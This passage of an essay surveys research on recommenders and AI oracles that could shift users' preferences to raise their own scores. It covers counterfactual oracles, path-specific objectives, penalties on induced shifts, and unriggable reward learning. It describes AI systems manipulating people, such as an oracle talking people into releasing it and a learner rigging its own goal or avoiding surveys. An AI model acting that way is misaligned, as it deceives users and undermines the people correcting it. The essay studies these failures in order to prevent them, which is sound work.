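Training can also ignore every case that the system might have affected. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would use its answers to talk people into releasing it if that earned a reward.

Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, at random. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

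R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F the outcome and S a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't change the outcome, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. This avoids the coin forecaster's incentive to exaggerate. The oracle must not be able to predict which answers will stay hidden, or it could be honest only in those cases.

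A music service might predict what a listener, Ana, will play and show her no recommendations in one session out of 100. If the system trained only on those sessions, it would learn that she plays album A 10% of the time when she sees no recommendations, and it would gain nothing from making A more tempting. But it would have to discard 99% of its data, and Ana would sometimes go without recommendations. Training would be slower for predictions about the distant future, because each example would be available only after the outcome was known.

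Like a holdout group, the hidden sessions still reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's tastes. A system that optimized its scores in future hidden sessions could use the ordinary sessions to make people more predictable. The oracle therefore also has to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its score on the current question, and *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that training may not produce such a model.

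Armstrong and O'Rourke use 26 fictional companies to show the gap between people who have read a forecast and people who haven't. If an oracle publicly predicts a company's profit, the actual profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The public forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In training, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

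Whether the gap matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that people can prove false by acting on them. The high forecast of Ebola cases described what would happen without intervention, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to intervene. But a depositor wants to know whether the bank will fail now that other depositors have read the newspaper. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the assumption behind a counterfactual answer becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. The paper favors forecasts that account for how readers will respond, but adds that when several such forecasts would each come true if given, as in the bank example, choosing one is itself an act that affects the outcome.

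A recommender has the depositor's problem, because it has to learn how people respond to what it shows them. When its forecasts are hidden, it learns how people choose unaided, which is enough for a correcting system but not for an anticipating one. Even unaided choice is hard to isolate when several systems advise the same people. If one navigation app hides its traffic forecast but its rival publishes one, drivers still respond to a forecast. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer.

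Paul Christiano's proposal for a human in the counterfactual loop applies the method to supervision. The system consults a person about a small random sample of its decisions. In every other case, it predicts what that person would have said and acts on the prediction. A music service could ask careful reviewers to judge one recommendation in 100,000 and predict their verdicts on the rest. Reviewers could then spend an hour on each case, which would be impossible if they had to approve every recommendation. However, the system can predict their verdicts badly, and the reviewers' judgement of what is good for Ana may differ from hers.

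Some designs try to avoid withholding anything from real people. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. No real sessions are lost, but the model has to predict accurately how people behave without the oracle, and the platform's log may contain no examples of this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead requires that training give a predictor no signal that depends on the consequences of its predictions. The paper expresses this as a symmetry condition, and a predictor that meets it could not steer a quantity towards a chosen target by pushing it up when it is below the target and down when it is above. But the paper imposes the condition only on the training process, because a predictor with lopsided errors would violate it, and an untrained predictor almost certainly would. The requirement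 therefore removes the reward for steering people but does not guarantee that a given model never steers them.

### Leaving the route through preferences out of the score

A planning system needs a score that doesn't improve when people change to suit it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, construct one from a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple version for a feed has two routes from a recommendation to clicks:

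recommendation → loyalty to the service → clicks

recommendation → preferences → clicks.

The system has an incentive to control people's preferences if a chain of arrows runs from the recommendation through preferences to clicks. The designer can remove the arrow from recommendations to preferences in the model that calculates the score, though not in the real world. If loyalty also affects preferences, the designer has to remove that arrow too. The score for a recommendation is then the number of clicks it would get if preferences developed as they would have after some default recommendation.

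In the A/B example, a year of recommending A raises its share from 63% to 70%, partly by changing tastes. Suppose recommending B doesn't change tastes, and B's share stays at 67%. A system that maximizes the share at the end of the year chooses A. A path-specific objective holds tastes at their starting point, so A scores 63%, B scores 67%, and the system chooses B. The system may be able to predict that recommending A would shift tastes toward A, but that shift adds nothing to its score.

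Under this design, the system still responds to changes that have already happened. If A's unaided share has reached 55%, the calculation starts from there, and A wins by 70% to 60%. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns one point, and a short path earns ten but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one, but if it knocks the person in through a random mistake, it then uses the short path. Responding to changes this way is sensible when people's tastes have changed for their own reasons. It is less comforting when the system changed them by accident, because the system then scores higher as a result of its own mistake.

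The researchers also tested the method in Krueger's simulated news service, over 100 runs. They treated readers' preferences as off limits but allowed the recommender to build loyalty by serving readers well. They tried three ways of setting the default preferences: freezing them, simulating a random recommender, and assuming that each reader's preference for their favourite topic slowly strengthens. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping looked better at first but ended with more drift.

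But the drift did not stop. Even random recommendations change these simulated readers, and accurate recommendations change them faster because those recommendations keep returning to the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides. Opinions shifted in the experiment on X, which gives some reason to doubt this.

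The score is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, the designer needs to know what someone would click if they saw one recommendation but their tastes had developed as if they had seen another. No such person exists, so no experiment can measure this directly. The designer has to simulate it with a model of how recommendations change tastes, which is the kind of model that critics of modelling worry about. A later owner could also change the score to include the effect of recommendations on tastes.

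### A reason to keep people the same

Suppose a friend introduces Ana to jazz. A system with a path-specific objective has no reason to encourage or resist the change, and it will recommend jazz once she wants it. A system that loses points whenever her tastes move away from where they began has a reason to steer her back, so this design can reward the manipulation that both designs are meant to prevent.

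Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to penalise unwanted shifts without freezing people in this way. They measure a shift by comparing how much users value the content they chose with how much they would have valued it if their tastes had developed in a way the designers trust. One trusted comparison is the user's original tastes. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with a random recommender, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. With equal weights, the system's score becomes

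value by current tastes + value by original tastes + value by tastes under random recommendations.

A system that changes people to suit its content raises the first term but tends to lower the others. The researchers trained both myopic and far-sighted recommenders with and without the two extra terms. Their simulated users began with similar tastes, and two regions of possible tastes made users' choices more predictable, which gave the systems something to gain by moving people there. The results are total values per user:

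| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender looks best if its content is judged only by users' tastes after it has changed them. Its content had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The ordinary myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, which is further evidence that myopia doesn't prevent influence.

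The penalty kept the far-sighted system's users much closer to both comparisons. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The improvement in the other two columns is unsurprising, because training rewarded it directly. The penalised far-sighted system also chose content that suited users' original tastes better than their current ones, as one would expect from a system with a reason to serve people as they used to be. The researchers themselves say that nobody should want a recommender that actively keeps preferences static.

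A real platform can't observe tastes, so the researchers also tested whether a model could infer them from 7,500 short records of what users saw and chose. The model relied on an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. It ranked the systems correctly, but it put the manipulative, unpenalised one at more than twice its true value. For far-sighted recommenders trained on this model, the estimated total across the three columns was 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it, while the true totals were 3.36 and 15.52.

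The random recommender is a questionable standard too, because a random feed also influences people. In the simulation, it moved users towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured. The penalty also doesn't distinguish manipulation from learning. If Ana comes to love an unfamiliar style because the service introduced her to it, her tastes will differ from those she would have had with random music, and the system will lose points for a change she may be glad of.

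### Goals the learner cannot rewrite

All of these designs must assume a source of information about what people want. A system that keeps learning its goal while pursuing it can interfere with that source. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A banker earns ten points and a doctor earns one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by deciding which parent to ask.

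They call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions can shift the expected result. If they can't, the process is unriggable, but the learner may still have an incentive to influence it. Suppose an agent gets a point for winning a chess game, and a coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it gets the point for losing. The chance that its goal will be a win for White stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

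In an uninfluenceable learning process, the learner's goal depends on a fact about the world that it can discover but not alter, so it has no incentive to influence people to change that goal. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a goal written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the learner can only find out what it is, but if someone will write it in an hour, the learner can write it instead. A designer can make the second case safe by telling the learner to pursue whatever goal would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still forge a message, but the forgery reveals nothing about what the real goal would have been.

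The researchers compared ordinary learners with these counterfactual learners in a small grid world based on the career example. They treated the mother's answer as correct and repeated the training 1,000 times for each case.

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary learner still went to ask her, because only hearing the answer could settle its goal. It earned 9.5 points, while the counterfactual learner went straight to the money and earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking, so its goal stayed unsettled, and it took the money. This earned it 4.9 points by its own scoring but −0.1 by the correct goal, while the counterfactual learner earned 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. It earned 5.2 points by its own scoring but 2.45 by the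 mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual learner.

A recommender could avoid asking questions for the same reason. If its score depends on its own estimate of how satisfied Ana is, and a survey would probably lower that estimate, it scores higher by not showing her the survey. An uninfluenceable version would aim for whatever Ana would have wanted without the recommender. It couldn't change that target, because nothing it does affects what would have happened without it. But it might still gain by changing Ana's tastes. If she now likes jazz but would otherwise have kept to folk, steering her back to folk makes her more likely to play music that fits the target.

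The operator would also have to know what Ana would have wanted, and there may be no record of that for people who have used the service for years. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. When Ana tells her feed that her interests have changed, she is modifying its goal, and the feed may have helped to change those interests. A design that prevents the feed from influencing its goal in this way also makes it harder for Ana to correct the feed.

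## Which preferences count when the system can change them

Even if an operator solved every measurement problem and could predict exactly how each recommendation would change Ana, it would still have to decide whether to judge the result by what she wants now, what she will want afterwards, or some other standard.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in the 2024 paper that also introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it disobeys one of her instructions. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might also find it easier to please her by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer minds eating badly. She would then be content, but she would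 have been horrified by that outcome when she gave the first instruction.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and a fixed formula gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ. It covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as tastes. The two central parts are

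T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the chance that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′

R_θ(s, a) = how a person in cognitive state θ evaluates action a in state s.

T is the complete model of influence that a planning recommender would need. With R, a person in one cognitive state can evaluate what happens when they are in another. For example, Bob can object today to seeing conspiracy theories next year, even if he would enjoy them by then.

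Showing Bob a theory makes him a believer, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back. As he is now, he gives each theory −100 and being left alone 10. As a believer, he gives each theory 100 and being left alone −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who evaluates | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

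A system that maximises the reward Bob feels at each moment follows the bottom row, so it converts him if its horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Bob and to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but it energises her, and then she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would object to converting Bob, because they think the system should listen to him as he is now, would approve of nudging Diana. Any rule that uses only the numbers and the model of influence must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by those people's standards. The cases differ because exercise is good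 for Diana and the theories are false, but the mathematics includes neither fact.

One reply is that the numbers must be wrong, because if converting Bob is so bad, his objection should grow with the number of later steps until it outweighs the believer's enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could exaggerate in the same way, so each could keep raising his numbers above the other's forever.

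### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Making people easier to please later | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Any change that the changed person will approve of | Ignores all earlier objections, and converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
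| Initial reward | The person at the start, looking ahead to everything | Keeping people as they were, or changing them if that serves their first wishes | Ignores any later change of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Whatever that person would have wanted, even if the real one comes to hate it | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone |
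| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | None | Rules out beneficial influence, and may leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait | Ignores later harm and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer declares correct | Whatever serves that state's wishes, even if it moves the person away from it | Somebody has to choose the state |
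| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Only changes that all of them accept | Often permits only inaction |

Many existing systems roughly match one of these. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resemble the first, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Most deployed recommenders, though, are closer to the myopic objective. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers partly resemble the second, because people rate an answer after it may have flattered or misled them. These systems can end up favouring someone's preferences without anyone deciding whose should count.

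Carroll and colleagues argue against judging everything by the person's initial wishes, even though doing so protects Bob. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life, losing 10 points per step by his own evaluation at the time. A system that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing for as long as it runs. A system that maximises real-time reward leaves him alone, although it converts Bob.

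The best policy under the final-reward objective is stranger. It pushes Derek to write at every step except the last. When the pushing stops, his old ambition returns, and he then approves of all the poetry he hated writing.

Someone could defend pushing Derek, since he said he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. Parfit (1973) offers a reply in *Later selves and moral principles*. He holds that personal identity consists of psychological and physical connections that come in degrees. When these connections have weakened enough, we may regard a later self as distinct from an earlier one, and past commitments bind it less. Derek the unhappy poet would then owe little to the young man's ambition. Bob's objection still protects him, even if the believer he becomes would owe little to the man he was, because Bob still holds that objection when the system shows him the first theory.

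### Changes that nobody would object to

Only two of the eight objectives leave both Bob and Derek alone without a designer having to pick the correct self. One forbids all influence on preferences. The other permits influence that is unambiguously desirable, meaning that for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

expected reward by θ's evaluation, with the system ≥ expected reward by θ's evaluation, if the system does nothing.

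If several policies pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career, so the system could pick whichever suits its owner.

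Doing nothing always passes the test, and it is often the only option that does. When Diana is tired, she objects to being nudged, so her trainer has to leave her on the couch. The test also gives a veto to versions of a person who will never exist. Suppose a service could offer Bob a course on weighing evidence, which he would like. He would hate the course if he believed in conspiracy theories. Because the service could turn him into a believer, the course fails the test, even if the service never shows him a conspiracy theory.

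In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) rejects part of this approach for people choosing for themselves. Bykvist argues that people deciding whether a life would be good for them should disregard what they would have thought of it if they had never lived it. The hypothetical believer could then no longer veto the course. But it would also be harder to count the unconverted Bob's horror against a believer's life. Carroll and colleagues warn that trusting our later selves is risky when a system has influenced who they are.

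Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to the problem of inaction by allowing influence within limits. They want a system to improve people's wellbeing subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper values, leave them with lives they endorse on reflection, limit how far and how fast it changes their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, then

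Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B.

The second limit matters because small influences can add up. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people whose values an AI system could affect. Those values changed drastically even when the system's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Mitelut and colleagues also propose a fixed limit on how much a system may influence values.

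The constraints have to work together. Bob the believer endorses his conversion, so asking him at the end would not protect him, but the rule about factual beliefs would. That rule would not protect a listener steered from folk to jazz by a service, because no false belief is involved. The formula compares averages, so if a system were equally likely to push a moderate to the far left or the far right, the average would not change and the formula would register no influence. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the sizes of δ and B and the choice of reference policy.

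### Influence compared with what?

The reference policy matters because influence is measured against it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference, intended or not, between how a person's cognitive state develops with the system and how it would develop if the system did nothing. For a feed, however, it is unclear what "doing nothing" means.

Suppose that after a year of recommendations, jazz makes up 30% of what Ana chooses unaided, and that the operator somehow knows what would have happened under four alternatives. The figures are invented:

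| Compared with | Jazz share | Apparent influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana a year ago | 10% | +20 points |
| No recommendations | 18% | +12 points |
| A chronological list of new releases | 25% | +5 points |
| A random list | 34% | −4 points |

Depending on the baseline, the same service pushed Ana strongly towards jazz or held her back from it.

Comparing Ana with her earlier self means attributing every change in her tastes that year to the service, even though a friend introduced her to jazz. It also means treating her tastes on one arbitrary date as authentic, when radio, family and earlier recommendations had already influenced them.

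Removing recommendations doesn't remove every influence on a person's preferences. Ana would still hear about music from friends, charts and other apps, and someone would still have to decide how to arrange the catalogue she searches. On a social network, the closest equivalent to removing recommendations may be having no feed, or no account at all.

Researchers commonly use a chronological list as a baseline because platforms can offer such a feed, but it isn't neutral. It favours whoever publishes most often and whoever publishes just before Ana logs in. On a social network, it also draws on the accounts she follows, some of which she may have found through earlier recommendations, as the experiment on X suggested.

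A random list gives obscure styles as much space as popular ones, which is a strong intervention for someone who has only heard the popular ones. The list's effect also depends on the catalogue, so if a label uploads 10,000 jazz tracks, random recommendations contain more jazz.

Experiments show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people gave up Facebook. They became less politically polarised, consumed less news and reported greater wellbeing. In the 2020 experiment, people who switched to a chronological Facebook feed showed no detectable change in polarisation. Besides taking place in different years and under different conditions, the first study measured the influence of having Facebook at all, while the second measured what its ranking added.

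The baseline should depend on the question. A company deciding whether to keep its ranking algorithm can compare it with a chronological feed. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, who would also change the pupil. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

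### Choosing for the person you will become

People face a version of this problem whenever their own decisions will change what they value. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to making her own decisions, and conservation work suits that balance. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her today. She has to decide whether her current values or her likely future ones should guide the choice.

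Some philosophers distrust the changed person's satisfaction. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which Carroll and colleagues summarise as a kind of change that happens to people without their intending it. If a service stops offering Ana folk music and she gradually stops missing it, her contentment is weak evidence that the service treated her well. But people also adapt sensibly to what they can have, and an operator who dismissed her contentment as false would be overruling her.

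L. A. Paul doubts that such choices can be rational. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul considers experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change what a person values. The person's earlier and later values disagree, and the person can't fully know in advance what the new life would be worth to them. Carroll and colleagues summarise Paul as denying that decisions that change the self have any rational basis. If this is right, an accurate forecast of how Ana will change doesn't give the service a rational way to choose for her either.

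Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is more optimistic. He recommends that someone facing such a decision think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The collective compares options by the weighted average of what each is worth to its members. This method gives definite answers, but they depend on how much weight each self gets.

A simple version for Bob counts only two selves and gives the believer a weight of w. Over three steps,

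value of leaving him alone = 30(1 − w) − 300w

value of converting him = −300(1 − w) + 300w.

Converting him scores higher if w, the weight on the believer's preferences, is above about 35%, so equal weights favour it. The method also assumes that a point means the same thing to both selves. If the believer felt everything twice as strongly, a weight of about 22% would be enough. A system that optimised this average could then raise it by making people fanatical as well as satisfied. Pettigrew proposed the theory for people making their own decisions, where nobody is trying to influence the result.

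### What the changed person would say

Governments have faced a similar problem with nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would be better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) explains that we apply this test by imagining that we ask the person after the nudge whether they are glad it happened. We suppose that they have unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought.

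The test fails when the nudge changes the person's values, as Paul and Sunstein noticed. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to stay childless but knows that adopting a child would reverse that preference. If a government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass. *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's more informal version of the argument for Cardiff University, adds that subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass too, if they made people value the result highly enough.

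Asking people both before and after the change seems an improvement, since it would protect Bob and the person who wants to stay childless. Pettigrew doesn't think this is enough on its own. According to Carroll and colleagues, his version requires the person to approve both times on a view that gives some weight to the values they hold at other times. Unambiguous desirability extends the before-and-after idea to systems that act over many steps, which is partly why it so often leads to inaction.

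A person's later answer may also result from the influence that the question is meant to test. Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, it is impossible to know whether it serves them well or has changed their preferences so that it appears to. They cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly changed participants' answers about their own views, and many participants then changed their views to match the altered answers. Similarly, an assistant that tells Ana "you love jazz" might cause her to love it.

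### Teaching and manipulation

Ana's unaided share for an album might rise from 10% to 20% because a service explained what to listen for, or because it played the album late at night when she was too tired to skip it. Her tastes change by the same amount either way, so comparing her preferences before and after can't show whether the service taught her or tricked her. A test of legitimacy also has to include how the change came about.

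Whether a changed preference should count depends partly on whether the person was deceived into it. A teacher who lies to a pupil is manipulating them even if the pupil ends up with better tastes. But a feed can also frighten people with a selection of true stories, and many changes of taste don't depend on factual beliefs.

Another test is whether the person has thought the preference over. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what to do when the moral judgements that people give an AI system change over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which the system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The system should learn from later answers if they reflect well-formed preferences, and keep asking if people's preferences haven't settled. Either way, its designers have to understand why the answers changed, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

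A more practical test is whether influence still works when people know its purpose. Pettigrew notes that nudges often work only on people who don't notice them. Someone who learns that a menu lists an option first to steer them may choose something else to avoid feeling duped. A good argument, however, still works on people who know that the speaker wants to persuade them. A service could tell Ana, "You may not like this album at first, but people with your tastes often come to love it," and let her decline. If the recommendation would fail once she knew its purpose, that is a reason for suspicion. Passing the test isn't enough to make influence legitimate, though, because cliffhangers keep people watching even when they know that is the purpose.

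People also have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time but would like to care slightly less about seriousness. He could do so by spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to strike the right balance. A service that served only his present tastes would never show him a comedy, but one that took his wish into account could recommend comedies without imposing anyone else's values on him. Such wishes seem to me the most useful kind of evidence about whether a change is legitimate, because they concern the change itself and not just the state before or after it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can express such wishes only indirectly. A system could also alter the wishes, so they are most trustworthy when the person stated them before the influence began.

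### Paternalism and neglect

A system that acts on its own assessment of which changes are good can be accused of paternalism. Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalists, who would help people reach the goals they already have, from ends paternalists, who would also replace those goals with better ones. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and would be better off in old age paying £200. Whether nudging them towards £200 respects their goals depends on whether it is irrational to care so much less about one's retired self. Theorists disagree about that, so anyone applying the distinction has to take a side.

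*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". The first covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The second gives more meaning to the claim that people want the choices they are nudged towards, but it covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein have in mind. Anyone who claims that a recommender serves what users "really" want faces the same choice between a broad reading and a more meaningful one.

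A system that refuses to influence anyone can be accused of neglect. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of its user, Charlie, and then serves them. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages them, although he might have come to question them. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and argue that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention. A system that leaves people alone also leaves them exposed to influence from advertisers and others with fewer scruples.

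The two charges don't apply equally to every service. People hire a tutor or a trainer to change, and can usually say how they want to change, so their consent answers much of the charge of paternalism. If Diana had asked for nudges on a day when she wasn't tired, her trainer would have a good reason to nudge her. Few people open a feed to have their politics changed, and a feed that doesn't try to change their politics doesn't neglect anything they asked for.

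Consent doesn't settle Alice's case, because she gave it and then withdrew it. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, it can't give her the help she originally wanted, but if it never does, she remains bound by a decision she may have good reasons to regret. Trattner's rule for pausing a topic on a feed suggests a compromise, in which her instruction holds for a period she sets in advance and then lapses unless she renews it. This would give her some protection from a moment of temptation without binding her indefinitely.

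## Who should do the accounting

A recommender doesn't have to model its own influence if someone else measures that influence and can act on the result. This could be the company that runs it, its users, or outside regulators and researchers.

| Candidate | Can observe | Goal | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommender | Every recommendation and response | A higher score | The next recommendation |
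| The operator | The same records, plus experiments and surveys | Profit, which usually requires people to keep coming back | Anything, including the score |
| Users | Their own reasons and regrets | What they value, though temptation interferes | Their clicks and whatever settings the operator offers |
| Outsiders | What the operator publishes or the law makes available | Public protection or research | Rules and penalties, usually after the fact |

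The recommender sees responses first, but training may turn anything it learns about its influence into a way of raising its score.

### What companies measure

The operator can run experiments whenever it likes, including long ones with holdout groups. It also has the best data and keeps collecting more. Meta (2025), for example, announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see.

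Companies also ask people directly about recommendations. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, and viewers agreed with its matches 63.2% of the time. Meta gave videos with a high predicted match a modest boost. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

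The wording of a survey question affects what the system learns to provide. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared three questions for Meta in 18 countries, each with 59,000 to 76,000 answers. One asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, another whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third best predicted whether people came back the next day. When the researchers used the third question to adjust the ranking, engagement and retention both rose.

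For subjects such as learning and DIY, the average correlation between answers about returning and answers about whether the video was worth the time was fairly high, at 0.69. For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it was only 0.51. People may expect to come back for celebrity videos that they don't consider worth their time, and a company that ranks by intention to return will show them more of those videos.

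These surveys are better evidence of what people want than clicks are, but they don't isolate the service's influence. Ana would give the same answer, that jazz matches her interests a great deal, whether a friend or the service introduced her to it. Even in Meta's randomised test, ratings may have risen because the new ranking found videos that suited people's interests, or because people's interests moved towards the videos.

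The published results also provide little evidence of what a company does when its users' interests conflict with its own. In both Meta studies, the change that pleased users also brought them back more often. Even YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos reduced watch time only briefly. A harder case would be a change that leaves people better off but permanently reduces how much they use the product. The company would have the evidence and the ability to make the change, but would lose money by doing so.

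### People who correct their own feeds

Users know things that logs don't record, such as that they were reading about an illness for a friend's sake and no longer need to. But they can't see what the system would have shown them if they had behaved differently, and they can influence it only through their clicks and the settings the operator provides.

Those settings now let users say more about what they want. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the version Meta launched in October. Facebook shows users a list of interests it has inferred from their activity, and they can add or remove topics or type what they want into a chatbot. After someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta promises that recommendations will change immediately in the main feed and Reels.

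It is less clear how long an instruction lasts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) explained that "Show More" and "Show Less" would also change a video's ranking score temporarily. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can make written requests (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026), which last three days according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

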